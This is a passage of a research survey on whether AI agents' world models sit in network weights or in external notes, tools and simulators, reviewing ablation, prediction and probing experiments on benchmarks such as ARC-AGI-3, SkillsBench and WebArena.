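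But these are expectations about games in general, and in the refuelling example a reasonable expectation led to a false rule about this particular game. Rodionov also cites ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examined 160 plays and found cases where agents wrongly applied an idea from a familiar game. The agent wouldn't have needed to correct its model of the game if that model had already been in the weights.

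The network has the model at the moment of writing, since its internal activity must somehow carry the rule that it is about to output. That activity is gone after the call, but the text remains. Codex sometimes crashed or froze during Rodionov's experiments. The scaffold then started a new conversation, and the agent had to work out from its files what it had been doing. These restarts show that the agent could continue without the earlier conversation. They don't show whether it relied on the program or the saved frames, since the files included both.

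Once the network in Schema has written the program and requested a search, the search runs inside the program. The scaffold then makes the planned moves without calling the network again, as long as each prediction is correct. Throughout the search and these moves, the program makes all the predictions.

### When the network keeps its own reasoning

An agent can do well on ARC-AGI-3 without writing a program. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. That score required a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

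The adaptation changed what the network could read of its own earlier work. In the standard setup, the network's visible replies stayed in the context, so it could leave notes for itself, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the scaffold discarded the network's private reasoning after every action. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The adapted setup kept the reasoning from one action to the next and replaced a long history with a summary, a step called compaction that Codex also uses.

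With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The effect was larger for GPT-6 Astra on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test networks. Depending on the effort setting, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one.

Neither setup gives the network any information about a game's rules, and both use the same weights. The 37-point gain therefore comes from letting the network build on its earlier work in the same game. This is strong evidence that its knowledge of the game was in the context. The weights evidently didn't contain enough of that knowledge to make up for losing the earlier work.

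The comparison tests more than the effect of lost information, however. OpenAI trains its networks with their reasoning retained, so the standard setup also makes them work in an unusual way. The network could in principle have written everything important in its visible notes, so part of the difference may reflect how well it chooses what to write down. ARC Prize wants to measure this ability, and expects a future general AI to manage with such notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard setup as the fairer way to compare networks. According to ARC Prize, the two setups measure different things.

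GPT-6 Astra's visible notes give some idea of what the context contained. ARC Prize calls them symbolic world models, but they mix state representations with parts of the transition function. The note "L8: hub q2" records the level and the current rotation of a mechanism, which is state. Another note lists where to click on the grid to rotate or lengthen a part, which belongs to the transition function because it specifies what an action does. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing advocate of symbolic models, welcomed these notes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but added that we don't know how robust the ability is.

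The retained reasoning is harder to assess because ARC Prize can't read it. ARC Prize gives the network no tools in the standard setup, but it can't see whether the provider's servers run any. So the near-perfect scores are good evidence that an agent can learn a new game without a program in its workspace, but we can't tell from them what form its model takes.

Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, doubts that models built outside the network are enough for general intelligence. In Potapov's game, the player can't see the maze and learns about walls, rivers and pits only by moving. On one group of mazes, asking the network to write notes before each move raised the success rate from 30% to 60% for GPT-5.5 and from 40% to 70% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Everything in the notes followed from the moves and observations already in the context, so Potapov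 concludes that the network doesn't work this information out internally when it reads the plain history. But writing notes also gives the network more steps in which to compute, and it may be able to work out where it is but need more than one step to do so. The notes could therefore help as a record, as a place to calculate, or as both. The success rates also come from only a few runs.

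## Experiments that add or remove memory and tools while the weights stay fixed

In Potapov's mazes, agents did better when they wrote notes before each move, although their weights were the same either way. Many experiments have this design. Researchers give a network a notes file, a set of instructions or a tool, take it away again, and measure the change. If S(W, M) is the success rate of an agent with weights W and notes M, the effect of the notes is

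S(W, M) − S(W, no notes).

W is the same in both terms, so a difference can't come from the weights. Something outside them must have caused it.

When an agent improves after something is added to its memory, the knowledge behind the improvement may still have been in the weights. Suppose a vending agent earns more after someone adds the note "Think about how customers respond to prices". This note only prompts the network to use what it learned about customers in training. The note "This machine sells four cans a day at three dollars" might raise profits by the same amount, but it also adds to the system's world model because it supplies a new fact.

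A difference of zero is ambiguous too, since the weights and the notes may both contain the fact.

### Telling facts from prompts

Researchers can use three controls to tell these explanations apart. An irrelevant note of the same length shows the effect of extra text. A note on the right subject with the facts removed shows how much mentioning the subject alone changes the network's answers. Invented facts can't have been in the training data, so a network that uses one must have got it from the note.

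In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents notes called "skills", which are files of instructions for a particular kind of task. On ordinary programming and data tasks, they compared agents with no skills, three skills found by keyword search, and three irrelevant skills of matching length. They also wrote 260 tasks that each depended on an invented rule, such as a made-up way of calculating a checksum, and put each rule in its own skill. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

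| Network | Ordinary tasks, no skills | Ordinary tasks, skills from search | Ordinary tasks, irrelevant skills | Invented rule, without its skill | Invented rule, with its skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96 | 96 | 96 | 0 | 98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 83 | 84 | 0 | 72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 93 | 91 | 91 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93 | 92 | 93 | 0 | 99 |

On the ordinary tasks, the skills from the search were no more useful than irrelevant text, probably because the networks had already learned how to do the tasks. On the invented tasks, the rule has to come from the skill, but the network still has to apply it, which may be why Haiku's success rate was only 72%.

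*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) compares similar conditions for data analysis. Agents without skills passed 68.3% of the tests. The pass rate was 67.5% with skills that a language model had written and 66.9% with equally long guidance about office supplies. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The remaining control, a note with its facts removed, can have a large effect. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) had networks write short news items and checked them against specific style rules. One version of the prompt contained general advice about news writing but none of those rules. The network Nemotron followed a rule about the word "over" in 15 of 43 items with this advice, compared with 1 without it. For a rule about sums of money, the count rose from 1 to 11 of 42. The rules weren't in the advice, so Nemotron must have learned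 them in training. If the experimenters had compared the full list of rules only with no note, they would have credited the list with some knowledge that was already in the weights.

### Notes that agents write from experience

The clearest evidence that notes can hold part of a world model comes from *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026). The study put agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and gave them no task. Every hour the scaffold cleared the agents' context and returned the objects to their starting positions, so only the agents' files carried over.

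After thirty hours, the researchers gave the 13 agents four goals, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 new agents with empty memory files. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the new agents. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers of five blocks, but only two of the new ones did. On a third goal, building the tallest possible tower, the two groups did about equally well.

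Cloos and colleagues then erased single pieces of knowledge. Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. When they erased every mention of this from one agent's memory files, the number of towers it built fell from six to two on average. Its scores on the other three goals didn't change. If the notes had worked only as general encouragement, erasing them would probably have affected all four goals.

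Another agent had found that a block goes much higher if it is thrown mid-jump, which even the simulator's designers hadn't known was possible. Without its notes on this, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the highest point. The network may well have learned in training that a thrown object keeps the thrower's velocity, but it couldn't have learned there that the island worked this way.

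Both erased notes described what an action does, so they were part of the transition function. The experiment is small, with three selected agents and five runs per condition, but it comes closer than most to removing one piece of a world model and observing the result.

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a larger collection of notes in a more practical setting, AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated applications such as email. The same network, DeepSeek-V3.1, attempts the tasks, draws lessons from the attempts and writes them as short notes, which ordinary software adds to a growing file. With this file, the agent's average score rose from 42.4 to 59.4. It rose to 57.2 when the agent didn't have the correct answers and had to learn from signs such as whether its code ran.

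Extra text alone doesn't seem to explain this gain. When the researchers instead filled the context with as many worked examples as would fit, the score was only 46.0. This control is imperfect because the notes also drew on the outcomes of the agent's own attempts.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also describe what amounts to an accidental ablation. In an older method, the network rewrites its entire notes file after each task. It once cut the file from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1% at the next step. The same network scored 63.7% with no notes. Since the weights hadn't changed, the drop must have come from the loss of the notes, apart from any effect of chance.

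In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), agents use websites and judge for themselves whether they succeeded. The network writes down strategies from its successes and warnings from its failures, and the scaffold retrieves the most relevant of these for each new task. The table gives success rates on the WebArena benchmark. The middle column shows results for an older method that stores records of earlier attempts.

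| Network | No memory | Records of attempts | Strategies and warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 46.3% |

A record of an attempt may contain all the information in the strategies, but the network seems to make less use of it. This illustrates the difference between information that is present and information that an agent can use. The strategies are also fairly general, so some may work by prompting the network to use facts already in its weights. The gains are therefore weaker evidence than the island experiment about where the facts are.

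The feedback an agent gets limits how good its notes from experience can be. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also had agents classify terms in financial documents and update their notes as they went. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when the agent saw the correct answers, but fell to 67.3% when it didn't. Nothing in a financial document shows the agent that a label is wrong, whereas an email program returns an error if the agent uses it incorrectly.

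### Notes from another author

Notes written by people can add facts that were in neither the network nor the agent's experience. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills written independently of the benchmark on 87 tasks that call for specialist knowledge. Reviewers rejected any skill that contained the answer to its task. The skills raised the average success rate across 18 combinations of network and scaffold from 33.9% to 50.5%.

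The gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). We would expect this if the skills supply knowledge that is rare in training data. On one task, the success rate rose from 1.9% without skills to 94.4% with them. The gain also depended on which network used the skills. In the OpenHands scaffold, the same files raised GLM 5.1's score by 25.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's by only 4.1.

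On three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before starting. These lowered success by 8 to 12 points, whereas the human-written skills raised it by 18 to 25. If skills only prompted a network to recall what it knew, we might expect its own skills to help too. But the agents sometimes never opened the skills they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and the need for a comparison with irrelevant text of the same length. Sha and colleagues' results make it seem unlikely that length explains much of the gain from human-written skills.

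The agents in AppWorld also wrote their own notes, but these notes helped, probably because the agents wrote them after trying tasks and seeing what happened. The notes could therefore contain new information about the environment.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also found that their method still works when a much weaker network draws the lessons, and that stronger networks improve the results only modestly. Much of the value of the notes therefore seems to come from the experience they are based on, and less from knowledge already in the network that wrote them.

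### When the notes and the network disagree

One of the island agents had mistakenly written in its memory file that stacking blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. Agents with the same weights and empty files built good towers, so the network evidently tended to use a sound method without the note. The agent with the note built some of the worst towers in its group. When Cloos and colleagues erased the note, the agent's score for the tallest tower rose significantly.

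In this case, the agent acted on the note. Some agents correct their notes. Another agent had recorded that it couldn't place the rock, then tried again from higher up and succeeded. But a false note can prevent the observation that would correct it, because an agent that believes placing doesn't work has little reason to try it.

Specific notes can mislead even when they are accurate. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that built forecasting models with either 21 notes from closely related tasks or 21 from other tasks. It had a working model after 9.2 minutes with the related notes and 21.4 minutes with the unrelated ones. But with the related notes, it stayed with the type of model recommended in those notes, and its final result was worse than with the unrelated notes.

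Human-written skills can have the same effect. They lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, and in some of these cases the agent gave up a better method it would otherwise have used. In other cases, the network determines what the agent does despite the skill. Li, Liu and colleagues found that agents in some scaffolds acknowledge a skill and then proceed without using it.

So neither a network's weights nor its notes always determine its actions, but none of these experiments directly tests what happens when the two conflict. A direct test would require first showing that a network has reliably learned a fact, then giving it a note that contradicts the fact and seeing which one its actions follow. Sha and colleagues showed that networks will follow an arbitrary rule in the invented tasks, but the networks had not already learned a conflicting answer. Networks may be much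 less likely to follow a note that contradicts something they learned well.

### A perfect simulator that agents rarely use well

The most direct test of an external world model gave agents a perfectly accurate simulator. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine networks that can process images, using four kinds of task. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, find their way through realistic 3D scenes, move objects with a robot arm, and push boxes to their targets in the puzzle game Sokoban. At each step, the agent could act in the real environment or try an action in an exact copy of it. In the control condition, the same network was not told about the copy and could not use it.

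| Network | Runs with at least one call to the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
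| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Six of the nine networks did worse with the simulator available, and only the two GPT-5 models did slightly better. Requiring agents to simulate each action before taking it lowered average success further on every task. Prompting GPT-4o and GPT-5 to use the simulator more hardly changed how often they called it.

Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help classify what went wrong. Agents often repeated actions in a loop, or kept making new plans without carrying any of them out. They also misread the simulator's predictions, or ignored them and became more confident in a mistaken belief. Runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often, although this may be partly because agents call the simulator more when they are already struggling.

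Qian and colleagues also gave the agents questions about spatial relations in still images, with a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never called it. Agents that did call it tended to request a video of the answer they had already chosen. The generator could produce a plausible video even of a wrong answer, which the agent then treated as confirmation. The researchers suggest that agents should instead simulate several possible answers and compare them.

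On the frozen lake, GPT-5 succeeded 77% of the time without the simulator, 82% when it had no simulator but had to write down a prediction before each move, and 89% with the simulator available. Part of the simulator's benefit may therefore come from making the network predict at all, which it can do from its weights. But the published call rates suggest 64 games per network, so these differences amount to only a handful of games.

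These networks are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and newer networks may use simulators much better, as GPT-6 Astra's use of its own programs suggests. Training also seems to help a little. After Qian and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen network on 531 successful runs, it called the simulator more often, and its success rate on the frozen lake rose from 45% to 48%.

If we count the simulator as part of the agent, the system stores an exact world model but often doesn't use it. An observer who tried to infer a model from the agent's choices would probably get a poor one, because the agent fails so often. By Clark and Chalmers's criterion of regular use, the simulator wouldn't count as part of most of these agents. An agent can also consult the simulator regularly without using it well, as Llama 4 Maverick did when it called the simulator in nearly every run and still did worse.

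Agents can leave notes unused in the same way. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) found that coding agents almost never looked in a memory store on their own, even when it contained useful facts. When the scaffold automatically inserted the facts at the relevant moment, they reached the context every time. In one test the scaffold replaced the history with a summary 138 times. The final summary contained none of the ten facts in the store, but the scaffold still delivered all of them.

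*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents with good skills under three conditions: the agent had to load all of them, could choose which to load, or had to pick them out from among unhelpful ones. Performance dropped substantially from the first condition to the last, although the right skills were available throughout. In the SkillsBench experiments, however, agents usually opened the skills, and many of their failures came afterwards. Whether a stored model gets used therefore depends a good deal on the scaffold and the task.

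### Moving the notes into the weights

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that notes are a poor substitute for learning. It calls an agent that only accumulates notes a "frozen novice", because the agent begins every session with the same weights. The paper contrasts this with human expertise, which comes from reorganizing knowledge as well as collecting examples. It recommends training the network on a distilled version of the agent's experience.

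*Externalise the Memory* (2026) reports on agents that act in a simulated physical environment. A teacher agent with access to a memory of past experience succeeded 49.3% of the time. The researchers trained other networks to imitate the teacher without the memory, but these succeeded only about as often as an agent with no memory. When the researchers added retrieved memories to the context of one such network, without changing its weights, its success rate nearly tripled and reached the teacher's level. They had not preregistered this comparison, but the one they had preregistered gave a result in the same direction.

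Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, had more success with a different kind of training. Their agent proposes changes to the way a small language model is trained, and a proposal succeeds if it makes the small model predict text better. The researchers ran 300 such experiments, then tested several ways of giving the results to the network Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows the gain on new tasks, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, for small models that generate text one token at a time.

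| Version of the agent | Average gain | Proposals that made the small model worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original weights, no records | −7.94 | 70.4% |
| Original weights, 300 records in the context | 4.04 | 40.8% |
| Trained to imitate the proposals in the records | −12.19 | 71.5% |
| Trained to imitate only the proposals that had helped | −22.95 | 66.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with predicted results | 17.06 | 39.2% |

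Putting the records in the context helped, but training on them directly did harm, because imitation trains a network to repeat proposals without learning why they worked. A change that helps one small model can damage another, so repeating it can backfire.

For the reinforcement learning, Lin and colleagues used a second language model with fixed weights, which read some of the records in its context and predicted how much each new proposal would help. Training then made proposals with high predicted gains more likely. This predictor is a world model stored partly in its weights and partly in the records, since it estimates the result of an action from general knowledge and past results. When the records stayed fixed, its predictions became worse than random guessing as the agent moved on to proposals unlike those in the records. The researchers therefore kept running some of the highest-rated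 proposals and adding the results to the records.

After this training, the agent made better proposals without the 300 records in its context. Something from the records had therefore reached its weights, though possibly not a world model. The network could have learned what kinds of change to propose without being able to predict how much each one would help. The agent also still gets the results of any earlier experiments on the current task through its context.

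## Tests of the network on its own

The agent that Lin and colleagues trained made better proposals afterwards, but it may not have been able to predict their results. A direct test would be to take away its records, describe a proposal and ask it what will happen. In a prediction test like this, researchers give a network a state and an action, with no tools or notes, and compare its answer with what the environment does. They can also examine the network's internal activity with a probe, then edit that activity to see whether the output changes. Both methods separate what is in the weights from the rest of the system better than a test of the whole system does. But the network still reads a prompt, which may supply some of the information that seems to come from the weights.

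### Predicting what happens next

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested networks as simulators of five text-based environments. The network predicts the environment's reply from the history of the interaction and the agent's latest action, such as opening a drawer. The table shows how often the prediction exactly matched the real reply. The last column is for a much smaller network trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions with each environment.

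| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 18% | 49% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 59% | 57% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

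The low scores partly reflect the strict marking, because a network can describe the right outcome in different words from the environment's. Three examples raised GPT-5's score on SciWorld from 13% to 49%, probably mostly by showing how the environment phrases its replies.

The last column shows that a small network can hold the rules of a household simulator, but it doesn't show that the network held them before training, because training changes the weights. The rules were also most of what the network needed to hold, since the prompt for ALFWorld and SciWorld fully described the starting state, including things an agent couldn't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The trained network also simulated ALFWorld homes well when they had new layouts and new types of room, which suggests that it hadn't just memorized particular homes.

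A simulator that predicts single steps correctly can still go wrong over many steps. Li and colleagues therefore let agents carry out whole tasks in the simulated environment, then replayed the same actions in the real one. In the household tasks, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents that worked in the real environment from the start. In the shop, the figure was only 67%, mainly because the network had to invent the search results. With GPT-4o as the agent, the shop figure rose from 56% to nearly 100% when the simulation started from real search results. The weights evidently held a good model of how the shop's pages work, but not of what the shop had in stock.

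*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, repeats this kind of test with newer networks and more realistic environments, including command lines, software projects, web searches and phone apps. Each network makes 2,170 predictions, and a language model marks each one out of 100 by comparing it with the real result. A prediction must match exactly where the result is determined, as when a command prints a file, but need only be plausible for things like the time of day. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6. The Qwen Team's own network rose from 54.7 to 58.7 after training on recorded interactions, slightly ahead of both. Newer networks such as GPT-6 Astra may do better.

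Web search was again the hardest part, and no network scored above 38 on it. Yet when the team trained a smaller network only on command-line sessions, its web search score rose by 11.8 points. Command-line sessions contain very little information about what a search engine will return, so the training must have improved something more general, perhaps how well the network keeps track of what has already happened.

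Prediction tests have also shown weaknesses in the rules themselves. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a 2024 test on text games in which even strong networks had particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes that happen without the agent acting. A vending machine involves both, since the number of cans falls as customers buy them, even when the agent does nothing.

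### What a prediction score leaves out

The environment's reply doesn't always show how its state has changed. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the state but may print nothing. A network that predicts an empty reply is then correct whether or not it represents the file as gone. To test whether it does, researchers would have to ask it to predict the result of a later step, such as trying to open the file.

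A prediction can also be wrong because the prompt lacks information. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a realistic environment may be too large to fit in one prompt, so the network may lack the facts that determine the outcome. For example, the network could reasonably predict four sales if the prompt omits that the machine has only two cans left.

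An agent may also act well without predicting well. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to predict the next observation in ALFWorld. They rewarded one copy for matching the actual next observation, another for matching an observation from an unrelated moment, and a third at random.

| Basis of the reward | Correct predictions | Tasks completed per attempt | Steps with no valid action |
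| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 46% | 11% | 63% |
| True observations | 57% | 37% | 19% |
| Unrelated observations | 27% | 35% | 14% |
| Chance | 53% | 30% | 20% |

Training the network on unrelated observations made its predictions much worse but made it three times as successful. In one run, the agent was holding an apple at an open microwave. The network predicted in its reasoning that heating the apple there wouldn't work, but it chose that action anyway, and the action succeeded. Che and colleagues found that all the trained networks considered more alternatives and repeated themselves less. The trained networks also produced far fewer invalid actions, which probably explains much of the gain.

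This result comes from only one small network, and the prompt listed the allowed actions. Still, it shows that what a network predicts when asked can have little to do with how well it acts. So success at a task is weak evidence of accurate predictions, and a good prediction score doesn't show that the agent uses its predictions to choose actions.

### Reading and editing internal activity

As a network processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe calculates w·h + b. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the result matches a known fact, such as whether a square on a game board is occupied, then test the probe on examples they didn't use for fitting. If the probe still works, the fact is decodable from the network's activity.

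The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that probes could recover the position of every piece from the network's internal activity. When Li's team edited that activity to encode a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. The original probes were nonlinear and might have computed the board themselves, but later researchers found that a linear probe was enough if it coded pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

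In a 2024 study, a network trained on taxi routes in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but its performance collapsed when the researchers forced it to take unlikely detours. The street map they reconstructed from its predictions contained impossible streets and flyovers. In 2025, some of the same researchers trained networks on planetary orbits. The networks predicted the orbits accurately, but the force laws implied by their predictions, unlike Newton's law, didn't carry over to new physics problems.

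These cases show why van Duijn and colleagues separate the weak sense of "world model", for which a working probe is enough, from the strong one. The taxi network's map wasn't coherent, and the orbit networks' laws didn't generalize. The strong sense also requires that the network use the model, and editing the network's activity is the most direct test of whether it does.

Van Duijn and colleagues think the evidence mostly supports the weak sense, and that the training data explain much of the difference. An Othello network trained on randomly generated games passed the coherence tests that the taxi network failed, while one trained on championship games did not. Random play reaches all sorts of positions, but experts play only sensible moves, just as taxi drivers take only sensible routes. If this is right, a network that learned about vending machines from accounts of well-run businesses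 may have a poor model of what happens when a machine charges an absurd price.

Probes usually find states, but probing Othello-GPT also provides some indirect evidence about the transition function. Every move flips pieces, so the decoded board could hardly stay correct throughout a game unless the network applied the rules for flipping them.

Editing also needs care, because the direction in which a fact is easiest to read may not be the one the network uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests for this by copying one component of the network's activity from a prompt about someone born in the 1980s into a prompt about someone born in the 1920s. If the network uses that component, the birth year it gives should move to the 1980s. The paper finds that probes fitted without regularization (a penalty that keeps the weights w small) tend to favour components that fail this kind of test.

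### Whether a decoded fact comes from the weights

A network's activity depends on its weights W and its context C together:

h = f(W, C).

A probe reads h, so it can't show by itself whether a fact came from the weights or the prompt. The source is sometimes clear anyway. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study that decoded the coordinates of cities from the activity of the network Llama-2. A city's name doesn't give its latitude, so if the prompt contains little more than the name, the latitude must come from the weights.

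*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case. The researchers placed the names of fruits on a grid and generated a random walk that moved from each fruit to a neighbouring one. They gave the network only the resulting list, such as "apple, lime, fig". A probe could recover from the network's activity which fruits were neighbours. The researchers used a new arrangement of fruits each time, so the weights could not have contained the arrangement, but they did supply the ability to build a map from a list.

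This study also distinguishes having a map from using it. The network was better at naming the fruit two steps to the right of a given one when the prompt also contained worked examples from other grids, although the probe could read the map about equally well without them. When Matsutani and colleagues removed the map from the network's activity, performance fell more with the examples than without them. So the network built the map in either case, but relied on it more when the prompt showed how other maps had been used.

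Most agents fall between the examples of the cities and the fruits. Suppose a network has read the notes file that gives the machine's chance of starting as 70%, and a probe reads 0.7 from the network's activity. The researchers would have to fit the probe on many machines with different probabilities, because a probe fitted on this one alone could learn to give 0.7 every time. If they change the note to 50% and the probe now reads 0.5, the number came from the note. If they delete the note and the probe still reads 0.7, the number is in the weights as well. The experiments on notes use the same edits, but here the researchers measure the network's activity instead of its actions.

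Another control tests how much can be predicted from the prompt without the network. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) studied agents that must either act on a request or ask what it means. Probes predicted which they would do with a score of about 1.0, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a simple classifier that saw only the words of the prompt and a few facts about the request scored 0.93 to 0.99 for one family of networks. A near-perfect probe score may therefore reveal little beyond what is plain from the text.

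*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applied this control to games with hidden information. In one game, the network repeatedly plays against an opponent with a fixed strategy, and the prompt lists all the previous moves. A linear predictor given the listed information estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did, since this takes little more than counting moves. For the opponent's type, which takes more reasoning to infer, the predictor performed close to chance while the probe did much better. In this case, the network had processed the facts in the prompt in a way that a linear formula could not.

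Researchers can also rename everything in the environment, as *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) does, to check that a probe isn't just recognizing familiar words. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) points out that high accuracy alone doesn't show that a network learned something in training. To check this, researchers can fit the same probe to a copy of the network with random weights. If the probe is equally accurate there, training doesn't explain its accuracy.

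### Looking inside agents at work

Van Duijn and colleagues found no internal evidence about agents in interaction. To help fill this gap, they suggest editing a network's representation of another player's beliefs in the middle of a game of Hanabi and checking whether the network then plays differently. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes measuring agents over whole runs, with internal measurements where possible, but leaves the experiments for later.

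A few studies in 2026 partly fill this gap by looking inside agents as they acted. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the network GPT-OSS-20B walk through mazes one step at a time. They could decode a rough map from the network's activity, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. After the network had reasoned about its move, its activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next step. The prompt showed the entire maze, however, so the decoded map came from the context.

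*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in five-by-five mazes. The agent sees only the neighbouring squares, and the prompt keeps a record of the squares seen so far. The researchers fitted a probe to rank the four possible moves by the remaining distance to the goal. The probe still ranked them correctly when a wall made a detour necessary, so it wasn't just measuring the distance to the goal ignoring walls. Across the three networks they tested, the probe picked the best move but the agent chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of situations. The reverse happened in fewer than 2%.

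Luo and colleagues then edited the activity during play to favour the move that the probe ranked first. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, and two larger networks gained 6 and 9 percentage points. The successful edits used a direction that they found by measuring how the activity changes when one move becomes better than another. Edits along the probe's own direction had little effect.

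This is close to the missing experiment, since the edits happened during interaction and changed the outcome. But the researchers had fitted the probe to correct distances calculated by an ordinary program, so some of the knowledge may have come from the probe rather than the network. They also replaced moves into known walls with the probe's best valid move, which may account for part of the improvement. A ranking of moves is also not a full world model, because it doesn't include what each move leads to.

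Realistic environments are harder. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent on live websites. The prompt listed everything on the page that the agent could click or type into, but about a third of the agent's actions referred to something that wasn't listed. For example, when asked to find a used car, it tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have. The network may have been relying on a general expectation from training that websites have search boxes.

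A probe could predict these mistakes before the network had written anything, with a score of 0.80 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. Editing the activity along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the mistakes but spoiled 7% of the valid actions. The edit was much less effective after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. Aghzal and colleagues also had trouble finding where the relevant information came from. When they scrambled the list of actions, the network could often still produce a valid action because it had used the same action earlier and that step was still in its history.

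Comparing two runs is also difficult. The usual method is to find two prompts that differ in one respect and copy activity between them. But in an agent, one different action leads to a different page, and after that the two runs have little in common. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that researchers should let the agent play on after each edit, since an edit that changes one move may matter mainly through its effect on later moves.

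None of these four agents had a notes file or a simulator. Their only memory was the history in the prompt, and their networks were fairly small, with public weights. So there is still almost no evidence from inside the network for the agents this question is mainly about, which combine a strong network with tools and external memory.

### Probes compared with recovery from behaviour

The maze experiment shows that a probe can detect information that recovery from behaviour misses. An observer who knew only the agent's choices would conclude that it often misjudged the way to the goal. The probe suggests that information about the better move was available but didn't determine the choice. Sobotka and colleagues found the same in their games, where the network's activity usually contained more accurate information about hidden facts than its answers to direct questions did. A player who acted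 optimally on the decoded information would have done better than the network in about 95% of games.

The weakness of probes is that researchers fit them to known facts. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute those facts from whatever the activity contains, including a plain copy of the prompt. The observer in the theorem instead follows a procedure that is fixed in advance and contains no information about how often the machine starts, so an estimate of 0.70 can only have come from the agent's choices.

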